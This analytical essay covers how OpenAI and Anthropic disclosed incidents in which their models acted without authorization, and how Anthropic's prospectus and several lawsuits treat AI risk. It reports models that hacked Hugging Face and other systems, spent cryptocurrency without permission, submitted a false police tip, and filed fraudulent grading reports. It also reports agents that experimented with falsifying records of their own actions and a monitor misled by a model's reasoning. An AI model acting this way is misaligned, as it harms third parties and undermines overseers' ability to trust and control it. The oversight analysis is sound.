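Twelve business days is at least 16 calendar days, slightly longer than the 15 days California allows for reporting a critical safety incident. But OpenAI's policy covers many events that California's law does not. The policy's main weakness is that complex cases involving third parties, which outsiders have most reason to hear about, will generally go on the slowest track.

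The next disclosures illustrate this weakness. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in mid-October OpenAI published four more incidents, all from June, and rated two of them critical. In one critical case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In the other, a model changed live systems while looking up public data. In a third case, not rated critical, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use.

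OpenAI discovered the wallet case in September and took at least eight business days to publish it, counting from the last day of the month, which is too long for the fastest track. It discovered two other cases in August or September, and any it discovered in August went unpublished for at least six weeks. Under OpenAI's own rules, however, such cases probably belong on the track without a deadline.

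Anthropic published another report on October 9, about Claude's unintended actions on real websites. The best-known case happened on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

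Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, although the delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months. The delay did no harm because the tip had been filtered as spam, but detectives could otherwise have spent those 81 days on a false lead.

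### How long each step took

The delays below are ranges where a source gives only a month or a week. A dash marks a date missing from the company or press accounts.

| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Told those affected | Published | Event to discovery | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | 10 days |
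| Anthropic: first three intrusions | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | 85–114 days for the earliest | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August | — | After August 31 | 182–242 days | At least 213 days |
| OpenAI: six September disclosures | From October 2025 | — | — | September 16 | — | 320–350 days for the earliest |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | — | October 12–16 | 67–96 days | 108–112 days |
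| OpenAI: other three October disclosures | June | Two in August or September, one earlier | — | October 12–16 | 32–121 days for the two | 104–137 days |
| OpenAI: false reports by an automated grader | October 6 | By October 16 | — | By October 16 | At most 10 days | At most 10 days |
| Anthropic: false murder tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 | October 9 | At most 81 days | 83 days |

Where the table gives both dates, most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident. Anthropic took about three months or more to find the earliest of its first three intrusions, then six days to publish. Shortening the time to discovery requires better monitoring, because a deadline like California's starts only at discovery.

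The Hugging Face case has one of the shortest delays in the table, partly because the victim noticed the break-in. OpenAI's own alert, triggered by models attacking its internal systems, came six days after the break-in ended.

In the October 6 case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports, and OpenAI disclosed the incident within ten days. This suggests that the company's detection or disclosure process had improved, although one case is not much evidence.

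The dates in the table can be uncertain. Forlini counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page in mid-October and dated the earliest to January, but Fried and Sabin dated one to the previous October. A single entry covering uploads in both months may explain the difference.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This addresses the mistake of June 27 by making a pause the default. The company also paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

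Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described wider changes. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused some training and moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

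Outsiders can check very little of what these reports claim. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI had used lessons from the break-in to improve the monitoring, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. Anthropic's results are more believable because some are unflattering. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic also released the transcript of that incident, so other researchers can repeat part of the analysis.

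METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further than its work at OpenAI. It lasts at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

Incidents that reach third parties are the easiest to verify. Philadelphia police had their own record of the tip, and Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 actions by its attackers. When a model misbehaves only inside a company, outsiders usually have just the company's account, including of when it discovered the problem.

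### Fast partial reports or slow complete ones

The events of July strongly support publishing early. Hugging Face announced the attack before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day. OpenAI's announcement was incomplete too, but it led Anthropic to find three intrusions within three days. If OpenAI had waited for its full report, Anthropic might have started looking five weeks later, while the organizations its models had broken into remained unaware.

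Early reports can be misleading about causes. Anthropic's first explanation was too favorable to its models. OpenAI first said that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but METR later concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. METR revised its own report substantially after each return visit. Publishing technical details early can also expose victims or reveal unfixed flaws.

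Companies can avoid most of these problems by publishing in stages. The July reports were fairly reliable about what the models had done and to whom, but much less reliable about why. A company could report what happened within days and explain why later, provided it sets a date for the full report. Without a date, it could publish a reassuring summary and stop there. Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may" issue an initial notice before it finishes an investigation. Changing that to "will" would fix much of what is wrong with the slow track.

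### Legal duties and what regulators did

State law did not clearly require any of these incidents to be reported. California decided that the Hugging Face hack fell below its reporting threshold, and New York's law was not yet in force. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the law, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the final version, after lobbying by OpenAI and others, did not. If the hack had to be reported, the requirement most likely came from the EU's code of practice.

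Official responses were limited. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases that involved government agencies, and it notified each agency. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November.

California may have reason to reconsider its answer about the hack, which it gave on August 10. Sixteen days later, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. This finding bears on SB 53's rule about models that deceive their developers, which can apply even if no one is hurt. The rule has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but it doesn't seem to apply here because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. It is debatable whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

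## Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic described its models' break-ins again in the prospectus for its first public share sale. It had withdrawn its first explanation with little consequence beyond embarrassment. But a false explanation in a prospectus can make the company liable to people who bought the shares and lost money.

### Why a prospectus lists risks

An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company selling shares to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky. The company must explain how each risk affects it, and the rule discourages listing generic risks that could apply to any company. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

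The Supreme Court set out the reasonable-investor test for "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh both the probability and the size of an event that may never happen. Anthropic could hardly omit the risk of catastrophe from its prospectus under that test. Nolan notes that Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

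Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of shares sue if the prospectus misstates a material fact or omits one that the law required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They don't have to prove intent to deceive. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Everyone who works on the prospectus therefore has much more reason to add a warning than to delete one.

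Specific warnings also protect the company. In 1993 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also explained in detail why the casino might not, including that it had not yet opened and had no record of earnings. The court held that no reasonable investor could have relied on the optimistic sentence alone. Congress wrote a similar protection into law in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic has to rely on the courts' version for its prospectus. That version covers predictions but not false statements about the present, and the warnings must be tailored to the prediction. A warning that "our safeguards may fail" would protect a company much less than an explanation of which safeguard might fail and why.

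### Risks that have already happened

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook cautioned that outsiders could misuse its users' data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so, and Facebook had known about it since 2015. The SEC treated this wording as misleading, and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let shareholders sue over the same wording. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands.

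The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result in 2021 against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had found a flaw exposing users' private data and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The Sixth Circuit took a different view in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), reasoning that risk factors are about the future and that investors do not read them to learn about current problems. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, and its lawyers appear to have drafted the prospectus with the stricter rule in mind.

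Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also disclosed break-ins by four of its models. Mills reports that in one case, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information.

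Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. This statement is narrower than the explanation Anthropic had withdrawn in August, because it does not address whether the models thought the systems were real. It is also one of the easier statements in the filing to test in court, since transcripts of the incidents exist and a plaintiff could ask for them.

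### What Anthropic warns investors about

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of the filing on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). The risk factors take up 93 of the public version's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). That is more than six times the length at which the SEC starts to require a summary. The section has about 40% more words than that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, which came second in Mills's comparison with 50,400 words. Meta's section is much shorter, at 15,600 words, partly because Meta went public in 2012 and risk sections have grown everywhere since.

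The warning about humanity's survival is one long sentence. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose existential risks if developers don't build and run it with suitable safeguards, especially if someone misuses it or lets it act with great autonomy. The more unusual warnings concern Anthropic's ability to notice trouble:

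- **Concealment.** Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result".
- **Safety research done by AI.** Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a related passage, in which Anthropic warns that it may not recognize a major acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred".
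- **Insurance.** The harm from a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

The risks described in the first two warnings make each other worse. If Claude helps build the tests meant to detect deception in Claude, a flaw in one model can weaken the tests used on the next one.

Anthropic also tells investors that safety can conflict with revenue. Its success depends on having the best models, and it concedes that their abilities may advance faster than its safeguards. One limit on how customers may use its models has already led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic warns that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or go elsewhere.

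According to Chakravorti, Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

SpaceX, which now owns the maker of Grok, is the nearest comparison to Anthropic among companies that have filed publicly. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15% of the document, compared with 28% of Anthropic's, and they had to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. Page counts can't show whether SpaceX left out anything material, but it gave investors a much shorter account of its risks.

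OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its own and had not decided when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors, and until then the public can't see its risk factors. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers for both companies would word a risk to civilization. OpenAI's lawyers will be able to start from Anthropic's wording, but if they copy it closely, investors will learn little about how the two companies differ.

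### From an outbreak to the share price

If someone with basic scientific training got past Claude's safeguards, used the model to make a pathogen, and released it, people could die, hospitals could fill, and cities could close.

Anthropic discloses in its filing that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing biological weapons. It warns that it would be harmed if such misuse caused damage or if its safeguards failed to prevent it. An outbreak could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Like nearly every risk factor, the passage ends with things that "could adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition", and by that point deaths matter only as a cause of expense.

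The number of deaths also stops affecting shareholders' losses once damages exceed the company's value, because a shareholder can't lose more than the price of the shares. US regulators use a figure somewhat above $10 million per death when they weigh safety rules. At $10 million per death, an outbreak that killed 1,000 people would cost $10 billion, which Anthropic could pay out of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz reports it had on hand. At 150,000 deaths the cost would be $1.5 trillion, the whole value of the company at its offer price. At ten million deaths it would be $100 trillion, of which shareholders would lose at most $1.5 trillion and other people would bear the remaining 98.5%.

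Courts don't award damages by multiplying deaths by a fixed sum, and Anthropic would be insolvent long before the damages it owed reached its market value. But there is still a limit to what it could pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell, who showed that a party unable to pay for all the harm it might do has too little incentive to prevent it. Anthropic comes closest to acknowledging this in its insurance warning, where it tells investors that it might have to pay for a disaster itself but doesn't mention that victims might not be paid.

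Judging harms by their effect on shareholders also changes which ones count. Anthropic's shares might hardly move if investigators never traced the outbreak to Claude, but they could fall a long way if a competitor's model caused it. Anthropic warns that an incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation.

### Objections to the filing

Chakravorti argues that the prospectus leaves out harms to the public. He compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he and Oxfam keep, drawn from investigations, court cases, and press and technical reports. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let a machine do their work. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", setting out who bears such harms and which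 remedies have worked.

Some of his examples fit poorly because they did not involve Anthropic's products, such as a person wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud algorithm and a Kenyan worker traumatized by labeling toxic content. Deskilling is a better example because it could affect the workers of any company that buys Claude.

A prospectus exists to help people decide whether to buy shares. Ortutay quotes Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, who praises the system for requiring companies to explain the risks clearly to investors. A longer prospectus would be a poor way to inform everyone else. A better place is the report that Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders at least every two years, on how it has served its public purpose and the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's disclosures on those subjects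 describe effort rather than results. That seems a stronger criticism than the one about the prospectus, because the law requires this report to cover people other than stockholders.

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) makes the related point that investors consented to the risk but nobody asked the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they become tied to public markets. She was worried about retirement savings and the financial system, though, so even her objection mostly concerns people as investors.

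Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down the danger. He observes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, as a concern raised by unnamed people, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. Staff have described the danger much more starkly elsewhere. The State of AI reports that about three weeks before the filing was due, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

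Lawyers have a reason to prefer saying that people have "raised concerns" to stating a probability of extinction. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), a company that gives an opinion in a registration statement can be liable for leaving out facts that undercut it. A stated probability would be an opinion that no director or bank could check, while it is true that people have raised concerns. Investors would also struggle to show that the vaguer wording misled them, since Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates were already public.

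Still, Mowshowitz is right that the reader loses information. Probability is one of the two factors in the *Basic* test, and an investor who read only the prospectus would learn that some people worry about extinction, but not that the chief executive puts the chance of it at one in ten or higher.

The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, while boasting of it to investors as a competitive advantage. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing partly supports Tegmark. Mowshowitz considers self-improvement the core business plan and reports that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. But Anthropic told investors about the hazard in the same document, so criticism of the plan itself is stronger than Tegmark's accusation.

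The last objection is that a warning doesn't commit the company to anything. Anthropic has told investors that its models' abilities may outrun its safeguards, but it hasn't promised what it will do if that happens, and the warning weakens the claims of any investor who later complains. Shareholders who find the danger too great can sell, but they can't outvote the founders, whose special share carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. Amodei made something like a promise when he rang the opening bell on November 19, pledging to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. An investor who sued over that pledge would probably have to prove that he didn't mean it when he made it.

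The prospectus has some indirect force, although it was not meant to control Anthropic's conduct. If Claude contributed to an outbreak, Anthropic could not plausibly argue that nobody had foreseen it, and bereaved families could quote the filing even though they could not sue under it. Now that Anthropic is a public company, it must also repeat its risk factors every year and report material changes each quarter. If it drops the sentence about models that hide their objectives, anyone comparing the two annual reports will see the omission and can ask what changed.

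### Whether risk factors inform investors

Researchers have mostly studied the risk factors in annual reports, and they find that these carry some information, but unevenly. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it, that they focused on the kinds of risk they faced, and that share prices reflected what they disclosed. *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) found that trading and price swings increased after companies added risk language. The link was weaker when a company's changes differed from those of its industry, which gives some support to critics who call company-level warnings boilerplate.

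Other studies suggest that much of the text is of little use to investors. Bao and Datta (2014) used software to sort risk factors into types and found that about two-thirds of the types had no detectable effect on how risky investors thought a company was. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) counted specific details, such as names, places and amounts, and found that the market reacted more strongly to sections that had more of them.

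By that standard, Anthropic's best disclosure is its account of the model that used a stolen password, because no other company could have written it. OpenAI could use the sentence about existential risk in its own prospectus almost unchanged.

Investors are also slow to notice changes in companies' reports. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that companies that changed the wording of their reports later performed worse than companies that did not, and that changes to the risk factors were especially predictive. Prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few people had compared them with the previous year's. Anthropic's second set of risk factors may therefore be more informative than its first, because readers will be able to compare the two.

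None of these studies tests a warning about human extinction, and share prices may not be able to reflect one. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone dies has no reason to pay less for the shares because of that risk, since any money saved would be worthless if it happened. Strong demand for the shares therefore doesn't show that buyers disbelieved the warning.

### Exaggerated claims about AI

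The SEC's early enforcement cases about AI concerned companies that overstated their technology. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to feed its clients' data into an AI system that chose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not back this up.

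Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and claimed that it removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that people were involved in the vast majority of orders, but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and weak finances. In April, the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers completed them by hand.

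Each case depended on a fact that investigators could establish by examining how the product worked. The same approach would work against a developer that told investors it tested every model for loss of control but had skipped one. It would not work if the developer had only called its safeguards "robust", which is closer to puffery. None of the four cases involved a safety claim, so it is uncertain how hard the SEC would look for a false one.

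A company could also exaggerate how dangerous its models are, since a warning that a model can help make weapons also signals to investors that it is powerful. Critics have long accused Anthropic of using fear as advertising. Investors would find it hard to build a case on those grounds, because they would have to argue that a risk factor persuaded them to buy and that the company was safer than it had claimed.

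### The share sale

On November 10, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. Demand was strong enough for it to raise both the number of shares and the price. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had priced 980 million shares at $83. Existing stockholders were selling about 24 million of them. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). About $79 billion of that went to Anthropic, before the banks' fees.

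The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which allowed the sale to go ahead but did not mean the SEC endorsed the contents of the prospectus. The cover must include a statement that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

The shares opened on November 19 at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. Five days later they fell below the $83 offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On Friday, December 4, they rose 11% to close at $91.88, so they had closed just under $83 on Thursday (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

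Section 11 measures damages from the offer price, which was $83. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first morning and sued when the shares stood at $80 would have lost $31.50 a share but could recover no more than $3. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something other than the misleading disclosure caused the fall, such as a general slump in technology stocks. While the shares trade above $83, buyers who still hold them have essentially nothing to claim under Section 11, however misleading a risk factor might be.

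If all 980 million shares carried a valid claim of $3 each, Anthropic would owe $2.9 billion, about 2,900 times California's maximum fine for one breach of a safety framework. Buyers have at most three years from the offering, until November 2029, to sue over the prospectus.

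## Lawsuits built on what companies said

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that plaintiffs might use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. Four people who pay for AI chatbots had already done so in September, when they sued Anthropic and three rivals, relying heavily on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Other plaintiffs have sued because a company said its product was safe, or because executives said the technology was dangerous. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding promises is a separate matter because it concerns the company's charter.

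### Claims that ChatGPT is safe

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others include negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

The deception count depends most directly on what OpenAI said. Florida must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. It doesn't have to prove that any customer read and believed the statement. For civil penalties, it must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

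Fraudulent misrepresentation is harder to prove, because Florida's courts require that the speaker knew the statement was false and that somebody relied on it. In that count, the state alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but showing only that OpenAI should have known may not be enough.

The maximum civil penalty is $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum under California's SB 53, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The maximum would be $10 billion if a court counted one violation for each of a million users, but $100,000 if it counted one for each of ten misleading advertisements.

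OpenAI's most obvious defense is that its claims were puffery. This works better for some of the statements than for others.

| What OpenAI or Altman said | Strength of a puffery defense |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Strong, because nobody can measure how central an aim is |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Fairly strong, because buyers expect slogans to exaggerate, though "Ph.D. level" invites a test |
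| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Weaker, because "by default" describes settings that people can check |
| Advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, with no mention of errors | Weak, because Florida objects to what OpenAI left out |

The claim about teenagers looks the most promising for Florida. The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check ages, and that parents get alerts only in limited situations and only if they link their account to their child's. If so, at least one important protection is off by default. OpenAI could answer that the phrase refers to its content filters. Much of Florida's evidence also predates September 2025, when OpenAI introduced parental controls, and a court would have to judge OpenAI's claim by the settings in place when the company made it.

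To defend the farm advertisements, OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT's interface displays a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. A court would then have to decide whether that small print corrects the impression the advertisements left.

A vague slogan can support a lawsuit when a company accompanies it with specific claims. In 2014, prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Uber, which had advertised the "safest ride on the road" and praised its background checks, although it did not take drivers' fingerprints. In a related suit by taxi companies, a federal judge refused to treat the slogan as puffery, because Uber had also compared itself directly with taxis. Uber settled with the prosecutors in 2016 for at least $10 million.

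Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately, but doesn't tie this allegation to a particular advertisement. The nearest thing to a checkable promise in the complaint is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Florida says required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. The state says OpenAI cut months of GPT-4o testing to one week in 2024 so it could launch the model a day before Google released a competing one. If that is true, OpenAI may have broken its own framework, but, as with other safety pledges, it would be hard to show that this mattered to consumers.

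Florida also uses OpenAI's technical disclosures as evidence. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes if a user made an unsafe request. Florida quotes this to show that OpenAI had known of the danger for years, and complains that the company never gave ordinary users an adequate warning. OpenAI can reply that it hid nothing, since it published the warning, but parents don't read technical reports.

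### The eight-state suits and OpenAI's reply

On October 14, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI separately under their own consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026) reports that these states also accuse the company of misleading people about its safety testing, and that they cite the break-ins by OpenAI's models as well. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

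The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No developer can yet guarantee this, so the order would amount to a ban. That is a broad remedy under a law about misleading consumers, since a judge who agreed that OpenAI had exaggerated its testing could simply order it to stop exaggerating.

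OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users. According to Levy, these include a parental permission requirement for people under 18, a version for teenagers that limits exposure to material on self-harm and violence, reminders to take a break during long sessions, and reviews of the company's policies by outside experts. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average gives little information about the few who spend hours on it, and the states are most worried about them.

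The teen version came out in August, and Fortune notes that all of the states' allegations may concern earlier events. This helps OpenAI oppose an injunction, which would govern future conduct, but doesn't help it avoid penalties for what it said before August. OpenAI's reply also gives the states more claims to check. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, had said the week before that some of the teen protections did not work as intended.

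Courts may never rule on puffery in these cases, because OpenAI may prefer to settle, as Meta did. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram.

Families have brought their own suits over deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, and a suit over the suicide of Joshua Enneking followed in November. The widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued in May 2026. These plaintiffs have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death, which the states don't need to do to show deception. According to Florida's complaint, ChatGPT itself told Enneking that it would alert the authorities if he described specific, imminent plans, but it did not.

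### Florida's request to stop new models

On September 28, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT, and misrepresenting the product's safety. Florida also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language.

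Here Florida relied on public statements by OpenAI's leaders in support of slowing AI development. The state argued that they had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier said that if Altman had meant it, he could join the request.

This is rhetorically effective but weak as a legal argument, because a company can want the whole industry to slow down without agreeing to slow down alone. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson made roughly this point, saying that the company supports policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The leaders' call for a slower pace is better evidence on the narrower question of whether a pause would be disastrous, since it would make it awkward for OpenAI to tell the judge that it would be.

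OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models shortly before Florida filed the motion. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal.

### Warnings that AI is dangerous

Four nonprofits, with Irreplaceable Education Fund as lead plaintiff, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they write that the companies' warnings are "not wrong", and they don't accuse the companies of lying about the danger.

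California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks, or superintelligence;
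- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

A practice is "unlawful" under this statute if it breaks some other law. Of the five practices, hacking fits this definition most easily, because computer-crime laws already prohibit unauthorized access. But these laws usually require intent, and the companies did not mean to break in. No statute forbids building AGI. For the broader practices, the plaintiffs rely on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers public health or interferes with the use of property.

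The executives' warnings are useful to a nuisance claim because they show that the companies knew of the risks. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a finding that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The local governments in that case had to reconstruct from old records what the companies knew decades earlier, whereas the nonprofits can quote the executives' interviews.

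Some of the plaintiffs' quotations are better evidence than others. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that was about six months before OpenAI existed, and he is not a defendant. Dario Amodei gave his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" more recently, while running Anthropic, but it is one person's guess, with no method that a court could examine. The plaintiffs' best quotation is Anthropic's warning about the limits of the insurance industry, from a version of the prospectus filed two days before they sued.

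None of these statements shows that a particular model on sale today will cause a catastrophe, and the plaintiffs face other difficulties too.

**Standing.** Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's dangers. That could be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on the basis of staff time it had spent responding to the insurer's policy. The argument is harder for the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the four plaintiffs, than for a group that had other plans, because AI safety is the Alliance's ordinary work. It would also be much harder to make in federal court, since the US Supreme Court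 held in 2024 that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing".

To prove causation, the plaintiffs must connect their losses to each company's conduct. After the Hugging Face hack, their opening paragraph lists four incidents, at a university library, an Australian health database, the Philadelphia police and Georgia's vote-count data. All four involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX depends more on harm that hasn't happened yet. Courts have traditionally stopped a threatened nuisance only when the harm was highly likely, and even Amodei's figure is only one in four. The *Basic* test in securities law is less strict because it also weighs the size of the possible harm.

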